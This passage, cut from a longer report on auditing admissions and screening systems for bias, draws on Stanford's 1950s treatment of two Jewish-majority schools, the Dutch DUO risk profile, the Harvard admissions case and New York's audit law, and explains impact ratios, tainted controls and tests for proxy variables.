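| 1950 | – | 5–6 | – | 20–33 |
| 1951 | – | 6–7 | – | 18–31 |
| 1952 | 20 | 8–9 | 67 | 16–29 |
| 1953 | 15 | 0–1 | 47 | 0–13 |
| 1954 | 9 | 0–1 | 29 | 0–13 |
| 1955 | 1 | 0–1 | 13 | 0–13 |
| 1956 | 1 | 0–1 | 13 | 0–13 |
| 1957 | 2 | 1–2 | 16 | 3–16 |
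| 1958 | 4 | 2–3 | 24 | 8–21 |

Fairfax's numbers fell suddenly, from eight or nine students in 1952 to at most one in 1953. Enrolment from Beverly Hills also collapsed, from 67 students over three years to 13 over the next three, but the evidence on timing is less precise than the ranges suggest. The collapse could have come a year later than the task force says, because one of the combinations in its appendix has 16 students in 1952, 13 in 1953 and none in the next two years.

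The dates are also uncertain. The task force's summary dates the fall to the class that entered in autumn 1953, after the memo. According to its notes on the registrar's reports, however, the 1952 report ended with the academic year 1951–52. If so, the column for 1953 describes students who entered in autumn 1952, before Glover wrote the memo. That wouldn't clear Snyder, because the memo describes a policy he had already been following, but it would mean that the memo recorded the policy rather than started it.

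Stanford was becoming more selective at the time, which alone could have cut the numbers from any school, but its task force found no public school other than Fairfax and Beverly Hills with such a sharp fall over any six-year period in the 1950s and 1960s. Lowell High School in San Francisco, which attracted many Jewish pupils, sent somewhat fewer students than before. Hamilton, in another Jewish neighbourhood of Los Angeles, sent slightly more. Neither had as high a proportion of Jewish pupils as Fairfax or Beverly Hills, so their steadier numbers could mean that Snyder targeted only those two schools or that his policy affected the others less.

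Enrolment figures also combine how many people applied, how many Stanford accepted, and how many of those chose to go. After the memo, Stanford's recruiters stopped visiting Fairfax and Beverly Hills, which could have reduced applications. Rumours of a Jewish quota could also have reduced them. In December 1954 a judge in the Pacific Northwest wrote to Stanford that he had been hearing about such a quota for more than a year. These rumours could help explain why the numbers stayed low, but they are a poor explanation for the first fall at Fairfax, which came before the judge heard them.

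Together, the memo and the enrolment figures are strong evidence that Stanford acted against applicants from these two schools. An auditor with only the figures would have seen that the two schools had an odd record, but could not have told why. Even with the memo, an auditor could not work out a selection rate for Jewish applicants, most of whom may have come from other schools.

Complaints about individual rejections were even less informative. In 1961 the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, asked Stanford about two rejected girls. Snyder replied that both had high school averages below 3.80 and that every girl admitted "on straight competition" had an average above 3.80.

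### Official records and the Dutch student grants

Dutch auditors had much better data when they examined a risk profile used by DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO used the profile to look for students who claimed the grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. The profile used three facts about each student and gave higher scores to those who were in vocational education, younger, or registered closer to their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate from the ranked lists.

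When accused of discrimination in 2023, DUO said, "We don't know what a student's background is" (DutchNews.nl, 2023). It also said that it had not officially evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012.

The first labels came from lawyers. Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023) describes a survey in which 32 lawyers said the student had a migrant background in 367 of 376 court cases. But students who go to court are not a random sample of those DUO investigated, and the lawyers assigned the labels themselves.

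The education ministry then commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC studied migration statistics by postcode but could not determine with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases the same way. The ministry acknowledged that students with a "traditionally non-Dutch-sounding surname" were more likely to receive home visits, according to Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) notes that nobody had hard figures on students' backgrounds at that stage.

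Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the group labels in May 2024. DUO sent it the student files, and the office added each student's country of birth and origin. It returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld figures for groups of fewer than ten, so the auditors never saw any individual's background. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, the non-profit that analysed the data, counts students as having a migration background if they or at least one parent were born abroad. Grandchildren of migrants count as Dutch, so the audit could not detect bias against them.

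Totals were enough because the auditors chose the groups well. They asked for the number of students of each background in every risk category and at every later stage, which was enough to measure any gap. They also asked for totals for each of the 180 combinations of education, age and distance. All students with the same combination got the same score, so the auditors could see which inputs put students with a migration background into the high-risk categories. This would not work for a model with hundreds of inputs, because the groups would be too small to publish.

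In 2014, students with a non-European migration background made up 22 per cent of the 248,650 grant recipients, 36 per cent of those the profile classed as high risk, and 63 per cent of those staff selected for a check. They were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be classed as high risk, 6.2 times as likely to be selected, and three times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong. The gap in risk classification came mainly from type of education and distance. They made up 63 per cent of students on the lowest vocational courses but 13 per cent of those at university. Age slightly reduced their risk scores, because they were older on average and the profile gave younger students higher scores.

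Staff decisions widened the gap so much that an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of it. Among students the profile classed as high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and suggested that their instructions, such as one to leave out student houses, could have had this effect.

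The 2019 results show how missing data can hide a gap. Students with a non-European background seemed to be classed as high risk at 0.9 times the rate of students of Dutch origin. But the profile gave no score to students whose parents' address was unknown, many of whom were refugees or other migrants. If they are left out, the published counts imply that the profile classed about 48 per cent of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 34 per cent of everyone else.

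Even official labels could not show whether the groups misused the grant at different rates. DUO had found more misuse among students with a non-European background, but it had checked them far more often, and its random samples were too small to correct for that.

### Looking for a gap without labels

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on migration background. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics to find ones the algorithm treats differently. It then checks the differences on data it did not use to form the clusters, to reduce the risk of mistaking chance for bias.

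The method produced three clusters when applied to 214,599 students from 2014. The profile had classed half of the students in one cluster as high risk, compared with 3 and 19 per cent in the other two. That cluster contained many vocational students living near their parents. The researchers used the official totals to estimate that 41 per cent of its members had a non-European background, compared with 10 and 17 per cent in the other clusters.

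This is a modest success. The profile had only three inputs, and the software found that students with the characteristics the profile penalised got high scores, which anyone could have learned by reading the rules. Connecting those students to a protected group was the important step, and it required the official data. Holstege and colleagues recommend the method only as a starting point for human experts.

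In response to the DUO findings, the Dutch government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that the education minister withdrew the risk profiles and had DUO choose students at random. In October 2024, a Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid, according to the timeline in *DUO CUB*. The next month, the data protection authority found that the algorithm had violated European privacy law, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports.

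### Inferring race from names and addresses

Most auditors cannot call on a national statistics office, so many of them estimate people's race. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes the probability that someone with a given surname belongs to each racial group, usually from census tables, and adjusts it for where the person lives. For surname *s*, area *g* and group *r*, the formula is

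P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) P(*g* | *r′*)

Here P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area, and the sum covers all groups.

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and 30 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to A. The applicant lives in a district that is home to 2 per cent of all As and 0.5 per cent of all Bs. Multiplying the surname and district figures gives 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.0060 for A and 0.70 × 0.005 = 0.0035 for B. The probability that the applicant belongs to A is 0.0060 / (0.0060 + 0.0035), or 63 per cent. An auditor who gives everyone the more likely label would label this applicant A and would mislabel about 37 of every 100 similar people.

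The formula assumes that surnames and addresses are unrelated within each group. Xin and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails, for example when relatives with the same surname live near each other. American regulators have used the method in lending cases, beginning with one against Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether such estimates could support penalties.

Wrong labels tend to shrink the measured gap because they mix the groups. If a lender approves 60 per cent of majority applicants and 40 per cent of minority applicants, the true gap is 20 points. But if a quarter of the applicants labelled as minority belong to the majority, and 5 per cent of those labelled as majority belong to the minority, the audit will show approval rates of 59 per cent for the majority and 45 per cent for the minority, a gap of 14 points.

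Labelling errors can also create a gap where none exists. A lender might approve 60 per cent of applicants from a rich district and 40 per cent from each of two poor ones. Of 100 minority applicants, 50 live in the rich district and 50 in one of the poor districts. Of 900 majority applicants, 450 live in the rich district and 450 in the other poor one. Both groups have an approval rate of 50 per cent. But an auditor who relies on addresses will label everyone in the rich district as majority, because nine in ten of them are. Only the 50 people in the poor minority district get the minority label, and their approval rate is 40 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for everyone else.

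Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voter records, in which people report their own race, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. They found that using estimated race instead of self-reported race could make disparities in premiums look smaller or larger. The errors varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and they remained related to premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. An audit can therefore be unreliable even when a high share of its labels are correct.

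Earlier work suggests reporting the range of gaps consistent with the estimated labels instead of a single figure, much as Stanford's task force did with its enrolment numbers. Using estimated labels to repair a model is also risky. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that corrections based on an estimated trait generally fail to make predictions fair.

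### The case against keeping the data

An organisation that records religion or race can use the record to discriminate. Yale's officials counted Jewish students because they wanted to limit their number. Glover made a version of this argument in December 1954, replying to the judge who had asked about a Jewish quota at Stanford. He wrote that the university could defend itself better with figures on religion, but that keeping them would leave it "open to charges that we kept the data to establish quotas".

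When Glover wrote this, he knew what Snyder had been doing. Snyder had not needed the data, and its absence mainly made it harder for anyone else to check what he was doing. The objection still applies to storing religion in an applicant's file, but much less to the Dutch arrangement, in which a separate office held the sensitive data and released only totals. Applicants have to trust that office, and a leak or a change of government could expose them to worse harm than an unfair risk score.

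Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on age or gender. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, introduced a possible exception where processing is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Holstege and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain how this exception fitted with the GDPR.

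### Yale from the outside

Yale's dean could count Jewish students because he had the college's records and staff. An outsider would have had to guess from names or schools. Going by names would have missed some Jewish students, particularly those whose families had changed their names, and wrongly counted some students who were not Jewish.

Schools and home towns would have been more promising. According to Stanford University's task force, Yale reduced Jewish enrolment from New Haven, Hartford and Bridgeport, and from public schools in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, and accepted that some non-Jewish boys would lose out too. An outsider with enrolment figures for those places could have compared them with figures for similar towns and schools elsewhere. The task force also says that Yale added a question about religion in 1934, but Synnott's note on the forms does not support this.

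The comparison might still have failed, because Stanford's task force was looking for a sudden fall, whereas Yale held the Jewish share of its classes near a tenth for decades. To show that the share would otherwise have risen, an outsider would have needed to know how many Jewish boys had applied, and only Yale had a list of those it had rejected.

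## Measuring the gap and choosing what to hold equal

Suppose an auditor has Yale's list of rejected applicants and a reliable group label for each one. The simplest test is to compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that the college admits. The rates are quick to calculate, but deciding which applicants to compare is harder, and that decision can make a large gap disappear.

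This example uses a new invented pool of 1,000 applicants. Group N has 800 applicants, of whom 200 are legacies (children of alumni). Group J has 200 applicants, of whom 10 are legacies. The college admits 80 per cent of legacies and 30 per cent of everyone else, regardless of group.

| | N: applicants | N: admitted | J: applicants | J: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacies | 200 | 160 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
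| Others | 600 | 180 (30%) | 190 | 57 (30%) |
| All | 800 | 340 (42.5%) | 200 | 65 (32.5%) |

Dividing J's selection rate by N's gives an impact ratio of 0.76. In 1978 the American agencies that enforce employment law adopted 0.8 as a warning threshold, known as the "four-fifths rule". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

The auditor also needs to know whether chance could have produced the gap. If *p* is the selection rate for the whole pool, here 0.405, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates is

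√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/800 + 1/200)] = 0.039

The gap of 10 percentage points is about 2.6 standard errors. If admission were unrelated to group, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in a hundred applicant pools. American courts have often treated a gap of more than two or three standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.

The ratio doesn't depend on the number of applicants, but the number of standard errors does. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.76, but the gap would be about 8 standard errors. With a tenth of the original number, the gap would be less than one standard error. A large employer can therefore have a statistically significant gap that is too small to matter, and a small employer's ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance.

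If the auditor compares legacies with legacies and other applicants with other applicants, the gap is zero. An auditor who reports only that comparison leaves out the effect of the legacy preference.

### Tainted controls

Suppose the college now adds a personal rating. Its readers give a high rating to 35 per cent of non-legacy N applicants and 20 per cent of non-legacy J applicants. The college admits the non-legacies with a high rating, rejects the rest, and treats legacies as before. Overall, it admits 370 N applicants (46.25 per cent) and 46 J applicants (23 per cent). The impact ratio falls to 0.50, the gap is about 6 standard errors, and J applicants make up 11 per cent of the class, close to the Jewish share at Yale.

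Yet the gap disappears again if the auditor holds legacy status and personal rating equal. Every highly rated applicant got in, regardless of group, and the only others admitted were legacies. If the readers marked J applicants down for being J, all of that prejudice is in the rating. The rating is then a tainted control, a variable that an auditor holds equal even though it already contains the discrimination the auditor is looking for.

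*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this included-variable bias. Its main example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. From 1955 the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its Black workers, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with doing the job. A regression comparing Black and white workers with the same schooling would have shown a smaller gap, or none, because it would have held the unlawful requirement equal. An auditor who compared only borrowers from the same neighbourhood would miss redlining for the same reason.

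Leaving a variable out can be just as misleading. Suppose the numbers in the invented pool stay the same, but the rating is a fair test of calculus for an engineering course, and fewer J applicants have studied calculus. An auditor who ignored the test would report discrimination by the college when the groups differed only in preparation. This is omitted-variable bias, which is very common because auditors seldom have everything the decision-makers saw. If loan officers look at payment history but the auditor's data omit it, any link between payment history and race will look like a penalty for race.

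An auditor cannot distinguish the prejudiced rating from the calculus test using the admissions figures alone. The auditor also needs evidence about how people produced the rating and what it predicts.

Jung and colleagues propose a way to use that second kind of evidence, which they tried on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. They first used everything on record about a stop, including race, to estimate the probability that a search would find a weapon:

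*μ* = Pr(weapon found if searched | circumstances, group)

They then compared how often officers searched people with the same *μ*. A fact such as the location of the stop counts only to the extent that it helps predict a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, and the disparity was substantially larger than in an ordinary regression that held every recorded variable equal. Finally, they asked how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn this result.

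This method needs a measurable goal. Yale could measure part of its goal, because it forecast applicants' freshman grades. An auditor could have compared Jewish and other applicants who had the same forecast, such as 80. But Yale said it also wanted character, and it had no later measure of character to check its ratings against. It could have attributed any remaining gap to differences in character.

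The economist Gary Becker proposed another test, which compares how groups do after selection. If the J students who get in do better than the N students, the college may have set a higher bar for J applicants. Jewish students at Yale in the 1920s had higher average grades, which fits the other evidence of a limit. But averages can differ even when everyone faces the same bar. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a bank approves everyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. If the white applicants above that line all have a 95 per cent chance and the Black applicants above it all have a 99 per cent chance, Black borrowers will repay more often.

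### When the ratio and the class list mislead

The impact ratio is poor at detecting disparities when a college admits most of its applicants, as Yale did before the Second World War. A college could admit everyone outside a group, reject a fifth of the group, and still pass with a ratio of 0.80. Suppose 100 of a college's 1,000 applicants are Jewish, and it admits 74 per cent of them and 92 per cent of the rest. The ratio is again 0.80, but the college has rejected 26 per cent of its Jewish applicants and 8 per cent of the others, so a Jewish applicant is more than three times as likely to be turned away. The gap in admission rates is nearly 6 standard errors, far too large to be luck.

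The reverse happens at a very selective college. If it admits 5 per cent of one group and 4 per cent of another, the ratio of admission rates is again 0.80, while the rejection rates are 95 and 96 per cent. Comparing odds avoids the choice between admissions and rejections. In the example with 100 Jewish applicants, the odds of admission are 74 to 26 for them and 92 to 8 for the rest, an odds ratio of about 0.25. The odds ratio for rejection is the reciprocal, about 4.

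Historians of Yale mostly have the Jewish share of each class, which doesn't reveal the selection rate, the percentage of Jewish applicants Yale admitted. Assuming everyone admitted enrolled, a class of 850 with 85 Jewish members might mean that Yale admitted 89 per cent of 95 Jewish applicants or half of 170. Kabaservice writes that in the early 1960s Yale admitted "a lower percentage of Jews than any other Ivy League college". This is much stronger evidence of discrimination if it means a percentage of Jewish applicants than if it means a percentage of the class, since a lower class share may simply mean that Yale had fewer Jewish applicants than Columbia.

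People who never apply are missing from both measures. At the invented college with the personal rating, J's impact ratio was 0.50. Suppose 80 of the J students who would have received a low rating hear about it and don't apply. The college still admits the same 46 J students, but now from 120 applicants, so J's selection rate rises to 38 per cent and the ratio to 0.83, which passes. The class is unchanged, with J still at 11 per cent. If some of the stronger J students stay away too, their group's share of the class will fall, but the auditor can't tell from the college's own records whether they were put off or had no interest in going. To find out, the auditor has to look outside the applicant pool, at who might have applied and where the college sent its recruiters.

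### The dispute over Harvard's personal rating

In 2014, Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to the use of race in admissions, sued Harvard. Much of the statistical argument in the case depended on the problem of the tainted control. Harvard's readers score applicants on academics, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, with 1 as the best. The personal rating covers traits such as likeability, courage and kindness. A 2 means "very strong" and a 4 means "bland or somewhat negative or immature".

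Peter Arcidiacono, the plaintiffs' expert economist, later published his analysis with two colleagues, one of whom had also worked for the plaintiffs. Their paper, *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022), covers applicants to six classes, excluding recruited athletes, legacies, people with donor connections and the children of staff. Harvard admitted 5.1 per cent of the remaining Asian American applicants and 4.9 per cent of the white ones, so an auditor who compared only selection rates would have found no disparity worth reporting.

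However, the two groups had different academic records. The top tenth of all applicants by grades and test scores included 7,225 Asian Americans and 4,963 whites, although whites outnumbered Asian Americans by more than 40 per cent overall. Within that top tenth, Harvard admitted 12.7 per cent of the Asian Americans and 15.3 per cent of the whites. Asian American applicants also had better extracurricular ratings than white applicants, but worse athletic and personal ratings. On the personal rating, 17.6 per cent of Asian American applicants got a 2 or better, compared with 21.3 per cent of white applicants.

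Both sides used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds of admission when the others stay the same. Arcidiacono's preferred model held about 350 characteristics equal, but not the personal rating. Its coefficient for an Asian American man from a family that Harvard did not class as disadvantaged was −0.466. Treating him as white would multiply his odds by *e*^0.466, or about 1.6, raising a 10 per cent chance of admission to 15 per cent. The estimated penalty was smaller for women. Averaged over all the Asian American applicants in the model, the penalty was about one percentage point, a fifth of their chance of admission.

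Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, included the personal rating and estimated an average effect of only −0.05 percentage points (Card, 2018, *Rebuttal Report of David Card, Ph.D*). The effect was slightly positive in three of the six years, slightly negative in the other three, and not statistically significant in any year.

| Model | Personal rating held equal? | Average effect of being Asian American, in percentage points | Significant? |
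|---|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono | No | −1.02 | Yes |
| Arcidiacono | Yes | −0.54 | Yes |
| Card | Yes | −0.05 | No |

Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that race influenced the personal rating itself. Asian American applicants got lower personal ratings than white applicants with similar records, even though they were stronger on most of the recorded characteristics that go with a high rating. Alumni interviewers, who had usually met the applicants, gave a personal score of 2 or better to half of each group. At a given academic level, racial groups also ranked in the same order on the personal rating as on Harvard's overall rating. Both experts left the overall rating out of their models because readers could openly take race into account when assigning it. Arcidiacono and colleagues write that accepting the personal rating as a control would give any institution a recipe for discrimination: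 "simply create a rating to penalize the targeted group".

Card replied that the personal rating rests on essays, full letters of recommendation and other material that the database does not contain. If white applicants were stronger in that material, leaving out the rating would make that difference look like bias. He also accused Arcidiacono of inconsistency for attributing Asian American applicants' higher-than-predicted academic and extracurricular ratings to strengths missing from the data, but their lower-than-predicted personal ratings to bias.

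Arcidiacono argues that a group ahead on the recorded characteristics is probably ahead on the unrecorded ones too, so he would expect it to have an unexplained advantage and finds an unexplained penalty suspicious. Card objects that the recorded strengths are largely academic, while the missing information is not. He notes that the gap in personal ratings shrank by nearly 30 per cent when Arcidiacono added school background and the scores for letters and interviews, and that it might shrink further with the essays. Arcidiacono and colleagues say that adding controls makes the gap larger. Both descriptions can be right, because the gap starts small, grows when applicants with equal academic records are compared, and then shrinks part of the way back as non-academic information is added. The dispute therefore depends on what the essays and letters would have added, and neither expert had a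 measure of that.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) found both experts' approaches defensible. It preferred most of Card's other choices, such as including athletes and legacies and modelling each year separately, and considered the results with and without the personal rating. In those results, the effect of being Asian American was negative but well below one percentage point, and it was statistically significant only when the model left the rating out. The court accepted that Asian American applicants had a 17.8 per cent chance of a strong personal rating, and that Arcidiacono's model implied a 21.6 per cent chance if race had no effect. It thought the model probably overstated the effect of race, but wrote that the disparity "has not been fully and satisfactorily explained".

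The judge ruled for Harvard, relying partly on admissions officers' testimony that they had not used race in the personal rating. That testimony is good evidence against a deliberate policy, but much weaker evidence about prejudice the officers did not notice in themselves. The judge also concluded that most of the disparity probably came from material Harvard received from outside, such as recommendations, or from real differences between applicants. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, for example, 43 per cent of the white students and 37 per cent of the Asian Americans had very strong recommendations. She held that Harvard was not responsible for any bias in those letters. Harvard may not be to blame for it, but an auditor measuring the effect of the selection should still count it, because an applicant whose teacher undersold her loses her place either way.

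An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2020, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard's use of race did not settle which regression was correct. A sensible auditor would report the estimate with and without a disputed rating. At Harvard, controlling for one rating roughly halved Arcidiacono's estimate and, in the model the court preferred, made a significant penalty insignificant.

### Alumni parents and home states

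Neither expert's estimate includes what Asian American applicants lost through Harvard's preference for the children of alumni. Arcidiacono removed legacies from his data and Card held legacy status equal, because both wanted to know whether Harvard treated applicants differently by race. The omitted effect may be large. *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2019) reports that more than 43 per cent of white students admitted to Harvard were athletes, legacies, children of staff or on the dean's list of applicants of special interest, compared with less than 16 per cent of admitted Asian Americans.

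*The disparate impacts of college admissions policies on Asian American applicants* (Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues, 2024) adds legacy status to the comparison as a separate step. It analyses 685,709 applications that 292,795 Asian American and white students made to 11 highly selective American colleges between 2015 and 2020, and excludes likely athletic recruits. The table gives the odds that an Asian American applicant attended one of the 11 colleges, relative to the odds for a white applicant who was equal in the respects listed. A value of 1 means no gap.

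| Held equal | South Asian | Southeast Asian | East Asian | All Asian American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year and colleges applied to | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Also test scores | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Also grades and activities | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also sex and family background | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Also legacy status | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Location and high school instead of legacy status | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
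| All of these and early application | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

For all Asian American applicants together, the gap was widest when the comparison held academic record, activities and family background equal, and it narrowed when legacy status and geography were added. There were also large differences within the group. In the simplest comparison, East Asian applicants did slightly better than white applicants, while South Asian applicants had odds a third lower than white applicants.

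Legacy status worked much as it does in the invented pool. Among applicants with the same test score, those with an alumni parent were more than twice as likely to attend, whatever their race. But among high scorers, white applicants were about three times as likely as East or Southeast Asian applicants to have such a parent, and almost six times as likely as South Asian applicants. The researchers had already held equal whether a parent went to another leading college, so the legacy advantage does not seem to come just from having well-educated, well-connected parents.

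To separate geography from race, Grossman and colleagues looked only at white applicants with high scores and no alumni parent. Those from states where more of the strong applicants were Asian American attended the 11 colleges at lower rates, so white students from these states seem to have shared the disadvantage. The colleges may have wanted students from every part of the country for reasons unrelated to race. But controlling for location can also hide discrimination. If an auditor of Stanford in the 1950s had compared only applicants from the same high school, the results would not have shown how Stanford treated Fairfax and Beverly Hills.

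These figures describe attendance, which the researchers inferred from where each school sent the student's final transcript. Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues (2023) had presented the same ratios as odds of admission in a preprint with the same title. The later wording is safer because admitted legacies are more likely to enrol than other admitted students, so some of the legacy effect may reflect students' choices. The data also lacked essays, letters and interview scores, so the remaining gaps are open to the objection Card made in the Harvard case.

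Federal investigators had seen the same pattern in 1990. They found no quota for Asian Americans at Harvard, but Harvard was less likely to admit them than white applicants with similar academic records. Most of the difference disappeared when the investigators excluded athletes and legacies. This traced most of the gap to the preferences for those two groups, but whether Harvard could justify the preferences was a separate question.

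### New York City's audit rule

New York City requires employers to commission a simple version of this test. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city's rules set no pass mark, but they require selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median.

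Because the required ratios hold nothing else equal, an employer cannot hide a gap by choosing a convenient control. The two versions of the invented college would have to publish ratios of 0.76 and 0.50. But a prejudiced rating and a fair calculus test would produce the same published ratio, and readers could not tell them apart. A plain ratio can also miss a penalty. Harvard admitted ordinary Asian American applicants at a slightly higher rate than ordinary white applicants, so comparing the two rates would not have suggested a penalty against Asian Americans.

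Using the median can hide a larger gap when an employer wants only a few people. Suppose a tool scores 800 N candidates and 200 J candidates, and 51 per cent of N and 46 per cent of J score above the median. The published ratio is 0.90. If the employer interviews the top 50, of whom 47 are from N and 3 from J, the ratio of interview rates is about 0.26.

The law also covers the tool rather than the whole selection process, so an audit could miss a gap that staff add afterwards, as staff did in the Dutch student grant case. New York's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can override people's conclusions.

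A rule like this would have done little to expose Yale's limit on Jewish students. Yale's closest equivalent to an automated tool was its forecast of freshman grades, which might not have needed an audit because Yale's own staff said it was not usually decisive. If an auditor had tested the forecast, Jewish applicants would probably have scored well, since Yale limited their numbers through other parts of the process. The required categories also do not include religion, so the published table would have counted most Jewish and Protestant applicants together as white.

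## Finding which inputs stand in for the trait

An auditor cannot tell from an impact ratio of 0.76 alone which input produced it. In the invented pool, 200 of the 800 N applicants and 10 of the 200 J applicants are legacies, and the cause is easy to see because the college treats the groups alike in every other way. A real screening model may have hundreds of inputs, and an auditor has to decide which to examine.

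The simplest tests need only the inputs and a group label for each applicant. More demanding tests also need the model's code or a trustworthy measure of the quality the model is supposed to select for.

### Comparing each input with the trait

An auditor can calculate the correlation between each input and group membership, and flag every input above a chosen cut-off. If *L* is 1 for legacies and *Z* is 1 for members of N, the correlation is

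*r* = Cov(*L*, *Z*) / √[Var(*L*) Var(*Z*)] = (0.20 − 0.21 × 0.80) / (0.407 × 0.400) = 0.20

Here 0.20 is the share of applicants who are both legacies and in N, 0.21 is the share who are legacies, and 0.80 is the share in N. A correlation of 0.20 is weak, and an auditor with a cut-off of 0.3 would pass the input.

The legacy preference alone lowers the impact ratio to 0.76, even though legacy status is a weak predictor of an applicant's group. About 95 per cent of legacies belong to N, but so do 76 per cent of the other applicants, so the best guess is N for everybody. The AUC, the chance that a random N applicant ranks above a random J applicant when ties count as half, is 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. Correlation measures how well an input identifies a group and doesn't account for how much the college rewards that input.

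In the second version of the pool, the prejudiced personal rating has an even weaker correlation with group, only 0.14 among non-legacy applicants, although the impact ratio in that version is 0.50.

Mutual information is a more general measure, which also picks up relationships that do not follow a straight line. It is the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the group:

*I*(*L*; *Z*) = *H*(*L*) + *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*L*, *Z*)

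where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows nothing about an applicant faces 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the group, and learning the applicant's legacy status removes 0.035 of them. This test would pass the input too.

Both measures are averages over the whole pool, so they can miss a rare value that reveals the trait almost perfectly. Sharma designed his test of "proxy capacity" to catch such values, by looking for the value or range of an input in which the group's share is highest. The difficulty is where to set the threshold. If an auditor flags any value shared by a set of people who are 95 per cent from one group, a group that makes up 80 per cent of the pool reaches the line when the value multiplies the odds of membership by 4.75. A group that makes up 3 per cent reaches it only when the value multiplies the odds by about 614. Sharma therefore fixes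 the multiplier, called the Bayes factor *B*, and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the pool, π:

*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π)

Sharma tried his test on 10,000 artificial records in which a fifth of the people belonged to the group. Members were concentrated in a narrow band of one input's values. At the strongest setting, they made up 91 per cent of the most revealing tenth of the records, above the threshold of 83 per cent for *B* = 19. The correlation was 0.02 and the AUC 0.52, so neither measure would have flagged the input. In real census records, being born in the United States ranked higher by mutual information as a clue to whether someone was Asian or a Pacific Islander than being born in China, India or Vietnam. Sharma's test flagged those three countries.

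In the invented pool, having an alumni parent multiplies the odds of belonging to N by 0.25/0.05, or 5. That passes the test if *B* is 19 but fails if *B* is 3, a level that Sharma uses in another experiment. Lacking an alumni parent multiplies the odds of belonging to J by only 1.27, which passes at both levels, so an auditor who tested only for signs of the disadvantaged group would not find a proxy.

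Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged input instead of removing it. In Californian census records, 29 per cent of people without a high school diploma gave their race as "some other race", compared with 12 per cent of people overall. Removing education from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma instead added a correction, calculated from the other inputs, to each person's education level. Depending on the strength of the correction, one version of this method lowered the 29 per cent to between 14 and 24 per cent and kept between 51 and 89 per cent of the accuracy that removal lost.

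This repair may not hold, because the income model still receives the other inputs, and a flexible enough model could work out the correction and subtract it. The test would not detect this because it examines one input at a time, and Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can each pass and still reveal the group together. The test also fails if the auditor estimates race from addresses and then tests ZIP code, since the race estimates already depend on location. Upstart, which funded the work, has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

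### Predicting the trait from all the inputs together

To catch combinations, an auditor can train a model to predict group membership from everything in the file. Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to judge the result, because guessing N for everyone in the invented pool is right 80 per cent of the time. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, use the balanced error rate, which gives the two groups equal weight:

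BER = ½ [P(guess J | N) + P(guess N | J)]

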